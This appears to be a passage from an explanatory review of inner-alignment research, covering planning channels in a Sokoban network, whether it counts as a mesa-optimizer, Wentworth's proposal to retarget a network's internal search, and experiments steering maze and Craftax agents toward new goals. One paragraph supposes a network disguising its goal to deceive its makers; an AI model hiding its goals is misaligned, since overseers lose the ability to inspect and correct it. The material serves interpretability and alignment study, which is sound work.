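The network can also abandon a route that leads nowhere. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target continued straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall, which produced a strong negative value. The weights that extend routes carried this value back towards the junction, weakening the failed branch and letting the alternative grow. When the researchers made the negative value positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a stretch of route had suddenly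 weakened beside a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

### How well the account holds up

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but left their immediate response to the board intact. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

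The researchers also edited channels to change the network's next action. The table compares the success rates of these edits with those of the researchers' earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Movement of the player | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The improvement for boxes is just under four percentage points, and each figure is uncertain by more than two, so the ranges overlap. The player's score improves by a large amount but is still low, partly because the test included moves where the player was pushing a box, and the player's channels don't matter during those moves.

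The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. The original network couldn't solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, because the values in its path channels faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain those values by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. On much larger levels the values faded again, and larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic.

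Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and similar weights for extending routes. Most also showed the mutual suppression between directions. So the mechanism is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

The researchers couldn't label 21 of the network's channels, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by a single square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, for no apparent reason.

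### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They used "agentic" to distinguish the network from transformers that fit a small model to their input, such as those von Oswald and colleagues studied. The first version of the paper had "learned search" in its title, but the final version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), has "planning" in its subtitle instead.

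Under the 2019 definition, a system must search through possibilities and must explicitly represent the objective by which the search ranks them. The network meets the first requirement, at least for the route of a single box. It represents both the winning route and the losing one, how strongly it represents each determines which survives, and changing those strengths changes the outcome. This counts as internal search even though the network never lists complete routes and scores them one after another.

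It is less clear whether the network compares complete solutions. It plans for each box separately, and nobody has shown that it compares different orders of pushing the boxes. The order matters in Sokoban because a good route for one box can block the next.

The second requirement is harder to assess. The researchers treat the strength of a route in the path channels as the route's value, and they tested what this value measures. They set up a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn. The longer route won because it reached the target with a higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won.

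The strength of a route therefore doesn't encode its length, although training penalized every extra step by 0.1 points. The network usually picks short routes because they tend to connect first, but it doesn't measure distance when it compares routes. A separate output estimates future reward, and the researchers think it counts the active squares in the path channels. That estimate doesn't affect the choice of route.

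The network could still be a mesa-optimizer despite this mismatch, because a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective. One could say the network's objective is to find an unblocked route from box to target. It represents the targets, and a route's strength falls when the route hits a wall.

But the same numbers store the route, help it grow and determine whether it survives. No separate part of the network evaluates finished routes, and the outcome can depend on which route had a head start. The researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the finding as "sort of a value function", but still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

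The claim holds if "explicitly represented" covers a preference spread across the process that builds the routes. If the objective must be something one could locate and read separately from the plan, the network searches but isn't clearly a mesa-optimizer. This stricter reading seems closer to what alignment researchers wanted from the definition, since they hoped that finding a search would reveal a network's objective. Here, researchers had to make two partly built routes compete to learn that the network wasn't measuring their length.

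## The proposal to retarget a network's search, and attempts to change networks' goals

In the Sokoban network, the numbers that represent a preference for a route also store the route, so there is no separate goal to edit. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a strategy for networks that do keep their goal separate, called "Just Retarget the Search". Other researchers were designing elaborate alignment schemes and saying these would work better with good interpretability tools, which show what a network computes internally. Wentworth argued that anyone with tools that good could skip the schemes and set the network's goal directly.

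### Two assumptions and three steps

The strategy assumes that the network has learned a concept of whatever its makers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". It also assumes that the network contains a retargetable search, which is an internal search that takes its goal as an input. Engineers would then take three steps:

1. Find the network's internal representation of the desired goal.
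2. Find the search.
3. Set the search's goal input to that representation.

Suppose an assistant has learned to search for plans that earn high ratings from its users. Engineers would find the assistant's concept of what a user intends and make it the target of the search, in place of the concept of a high rating. The assistant would plan as skilfully as before, but to do what the user intends.

The first assumption rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds and networks will form much the same concepts if they learn from the same environment. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, illustrates it with a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Soon the only facts that still help to predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for both a superintelligence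 and a person, so both have reason to use a concept like energy. Human values may be a harder case. One commenter on the 2025 post argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built and may come less naturally to an AI.

Wentworth guessed in 2022 that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values". He also expected that engineers would have to build the goal from the network's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and reset it repeatedly during training, starting while the search was only partly formed.

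If all this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because engineers would choose the internal goal themselves. They would still have to choose the right one, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He offered it as a baseline for thinking about the remaining problems. He added that a network without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous capability requires search, which Demski had doubted in 2019.

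### Why training might produce such a search

Many readers of the proposal pictured a search that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones, which they thought too wasteful for training to favour. Wentworth answered them five days after the proposal in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. For example, a program that solves a maze by working backwards from the exit can take any exit as its goal, so it is retargetable in Wentworth's sense even though it never compares two routes.

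People planning a trip to the grocery store start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and then pick a store close to where they will be, rather than listing complete trips. They also break problems into parts. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, they can first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same method with a different destination. A search that calls itself like this must take its goal as an input, because each part of the problem has its own goal. This is Wentworth's main reason for expecting search to be retargetable.

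He expects networks to learn search because, he argues, training favours compact algorithms. If an algorithm uses only some of a network's weights, the others can take any value, so more weight settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. For a network that faces many kinds of problem, one general search that takes a goal as input would use fewer weights than a separate method for each kind.

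The argument is weaker for a single forward pass of a transformer, because each layer that calls the search would need its own copy. Recurrent networks and language models that write out their reasoning can reuse one copy.

### Heuristics for mazes and for chess

Even a general search needs heuristics to guide it if it is to be fast. If each heuristic served only one goal, a retargeted search might be too slow to be useful. Wentworth's answer is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution as a guide to the original problem.

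The A* algorithm shows how this works in a maze. For each square it has reached, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the square with the lowest total first. Ignoring the walls makes the remaining distance easy to estimate, because without them the shortest path is a straight line. Suppose A* has reached two squares, each six steps from the start. One is 3 columns and 4 rows from the exit, a straight-line distance of 5, so its total is 11. The other is 5 columns and 12 rows away, a distance of 13, so its total is 19. A* continues from the first square. If someone moves the exit next to the second square, the same formula reverses the order, and nobody has to design or learn a new heuristic.

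Wentworth thinks most heuristics, like this one, depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar benefits from settling the time first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a search, which could in principle take any goal, with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal depended instead on how many pawns it has, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless too. The commenter expected that equally good heuristics for the new goal would require a whole new learning process.

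The examples differ in how much the goal changes. Two exits of a maze differ only in position, whereas winning and having pawns require different play. A change from "earn high ratings" to "do what the user intends" falls in between. Knowledge of how the world works would serve both goals, but a learned sense of which answers please people could misdirect a search for what they actually want.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

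Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments that retargeting was an interesting baseline but gave two reasons for preferring the complicated schemes. Those schemes don't require the network to contain a retargetable search, which Shah thought the important systems probably wouldn't have. They can also use weak interpretability tools. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, one could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can locate the opponent's goal.

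Shah doubted the search assumption partly because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only fairly weak arguments in its favour. Search also takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the selection happens in deciding which plans to propose. If only one plan in 10^100 is good enough, finding it takes about 332 bits of selection, counted as in the maze with 1,024 routes. Choosing the best of a million proposals supplies about 20 of those bits, and whatever produced the proposals has to supply the other 312. Changing the goal the network uses to compare its million plans would not change the process that supplies those 312 bits.

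Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to have brute-force search in mind, and gave the maze heuristic as an example of good proposals that don't depend on the goal. Shah then distinguished two designs. If the whole network is one search with one permanent goal, training should fill it with heuristics for that goal. If the search is a subroutine, another part of the network must set its goals from moment to moment, and Shah asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed goal. He also asked why, if a fixed goal worked so well, training hadn't already produced one.

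Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, but he wanted to change only its outermost call. On the drive to Seattle, the outermost call is "reach Seattle", and "reach Sacramento" is a call within it. If someone changes the outermost destination to Denver, the search can find new intermediate stops. Setting every call's destination to Denver would break the search, because it could no longer plan a route to any intermediate stop.

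Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he wasn't sure where in the design the network's concepts would be. But he expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part. Shah also didn't think one could retarget an adult human, even with full power to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought one could, because people already plan for whatever goals their jobs give them, although the result would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal person.

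### Competition, deception and scattered values

The commenter who raised Stockfish also worried that even if engineers managed to point an AI at human values, it might lose to AIs whose heuristics suited their original goals. Another commenter answered that general AI systems would, by definition, cope well with new tasks, and that people with tools good enough to retarget one system could probably retarget every relevant one. Those systems would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The first commenter wasn't persuaded and compared the likely gap between retargeted and unmodified AIs to the gap between an outdated machine-learning method and modern training. The dispute depends on how many AIs would be left unmodified, and interpretability research can't determine that number.

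A network that is trying to deceive its makers could disguise its goal, which would undermine the first two steps. One reply was to run the interpretability tools continuously from the start of training, to detect a goal before the network can hide it. This would take a lot of compute, but it fits Wentworth's expectation that engineers would have to retarget the search throughout training.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2023 Version* and its 2025 update both still put retargeting at the end of his typical route to success. His own research is on natural abstraction, because engineers can't insert a concept until they know what form concepts take inside a network. Researchers have mostly guessed at that form, for example by treating each neuron as one concept, but then found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 he wrote that if training doesn't tend to produce general-purpose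 search after all, a theory of abstraction would still make interpretability much more powerful. By the end of 2025, he and his collaborator David Lorell had some mathematical results about which information survives over long distances, and were still looking for their next step.

Under the 2025 post, a commenter disputed the idea that a mind has a single place for its goal. The commenter imagined editing a person who will spend 50 years on a desert island so that they devote much of that time to one problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would wonder why they were doing it, and their habits, principles and other interests would pull them away. Removing their ability to ask such open-ended questions would also damage their mathematics, which depends on it. Another commenter replied that people can plan for goals they don't hold almost as well as for their own, so planning skill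 must be fairly independent of goals. The first commenter agreed that this holds over periods of about ten minutes. Both could be right, since a mind might contain a retargetable search and still have no setting that controls its behavior for years.

### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a real network. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

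They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the length of the walk. This looks more like a reaction to seeing cheese nearby than a comparison of routes.

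About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and 11 of them were active near the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 with ones from other mazes, a form of activation patching. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

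Next they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, as if there were cheese at the matching point in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Errors accumulate, so a mouse that took each step correctly with probability 0.695 would finish a ten-step route without a mistake less than 3 percent of the time. Squares far from the path to the top right were the hardest to steer towards. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

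They could also weaken one tendency or strengthen another. They recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present. When they subtracted that difference, the mouse often behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They partly steered its behaviour by changing where it acted as if there were cheese, while its tendency to go to cheese stayed the same. A destination can be the goal input of a search, as it is in A*, but they didn't show that this network searches.

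### Reading a goal without changing it

Paul Colognese and Arun Jose wanted to be able to identify a network's goal before anyone tried to change it. *High-level interpretability* (2023) defined an internal objective as the criterion by which a network selects actions that lead to its target outcome. This definition covers heuristics as well as search. They reasoned that a network heading for cheese must track where the cheese is, but needn't track objects irrelevant to that goal.

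They compared three maze networks with the same design. One had trained with cheese spread over a large area and reliably went to it, one had trained with cheese only in the top-right corner and went to the corner, and one had random weights. Using about 1,500 maze images, they trained probes to locate the cheese from each network's activations. In the middle and later layers, the probes did best on the network that goes to cheese. When the mazes also contained a red gem, probes on that network located the cheese and the mouse well, but located the gem about as poorly as probes on the random network did.

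Both results matched the predictions, but the method needs a list of possible goals. It can't distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both have to encode the cheese's location. It also couldn't detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all three networks encoded the corner's location. The gem was harder to find even in the original image, which may explain part of the difference. Colognese and Jose didn't change any goals or test whether the networks search.

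### Looking for a goal input in stronger agents

The chess network Leela is a more promising place to look for a search, since it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. But Jenner thought it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains a retargetable search. Any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and it could work without representing the objective of winning. This is an informed guess, since Jenner's team didn't look for a goal input, but it is plausible because Leela has only had one goal and nothing in training favored keeping that goal separate.

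Thomas Bush, who had earlier helped find the plans in the Sokoban network, chose a game that might provide such a reason. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, a player must gather resources, make tools and fight monsters to complete a long series of achievements. *Searching for Goals* describes how Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on a billion steps of the game and then tried to retarget it in two ways.

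The first attempt was close to Wentworth's proposal. Bush trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations, intending to replace it with another. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observations, because the situation usually makes the next sensible task obvious. Adding the probes' patterns to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

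The second attempt changed the agent's weights. Bush trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. With 50,000 copied weights, the original would hunt cows, craft torches or build bridges across water.

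This did change what the agent pursued, but Bush doesn't think it changed the goal of a search. The new weights probably strengthened reactions the agent already had, such as approaching a cow when one is in view. He concluded that the agent has partly "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range reasoning that can take on a new goal. The method also differs from Wentworth's in practice, because each new goal needed its own round of training before there was anything to copy, and Bush found no common set of goal weights that could be adapted to any goal. All the goals he tried already helped the agent in the normal game. He suggests this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned from their training text about almost any goal people would want to give them.
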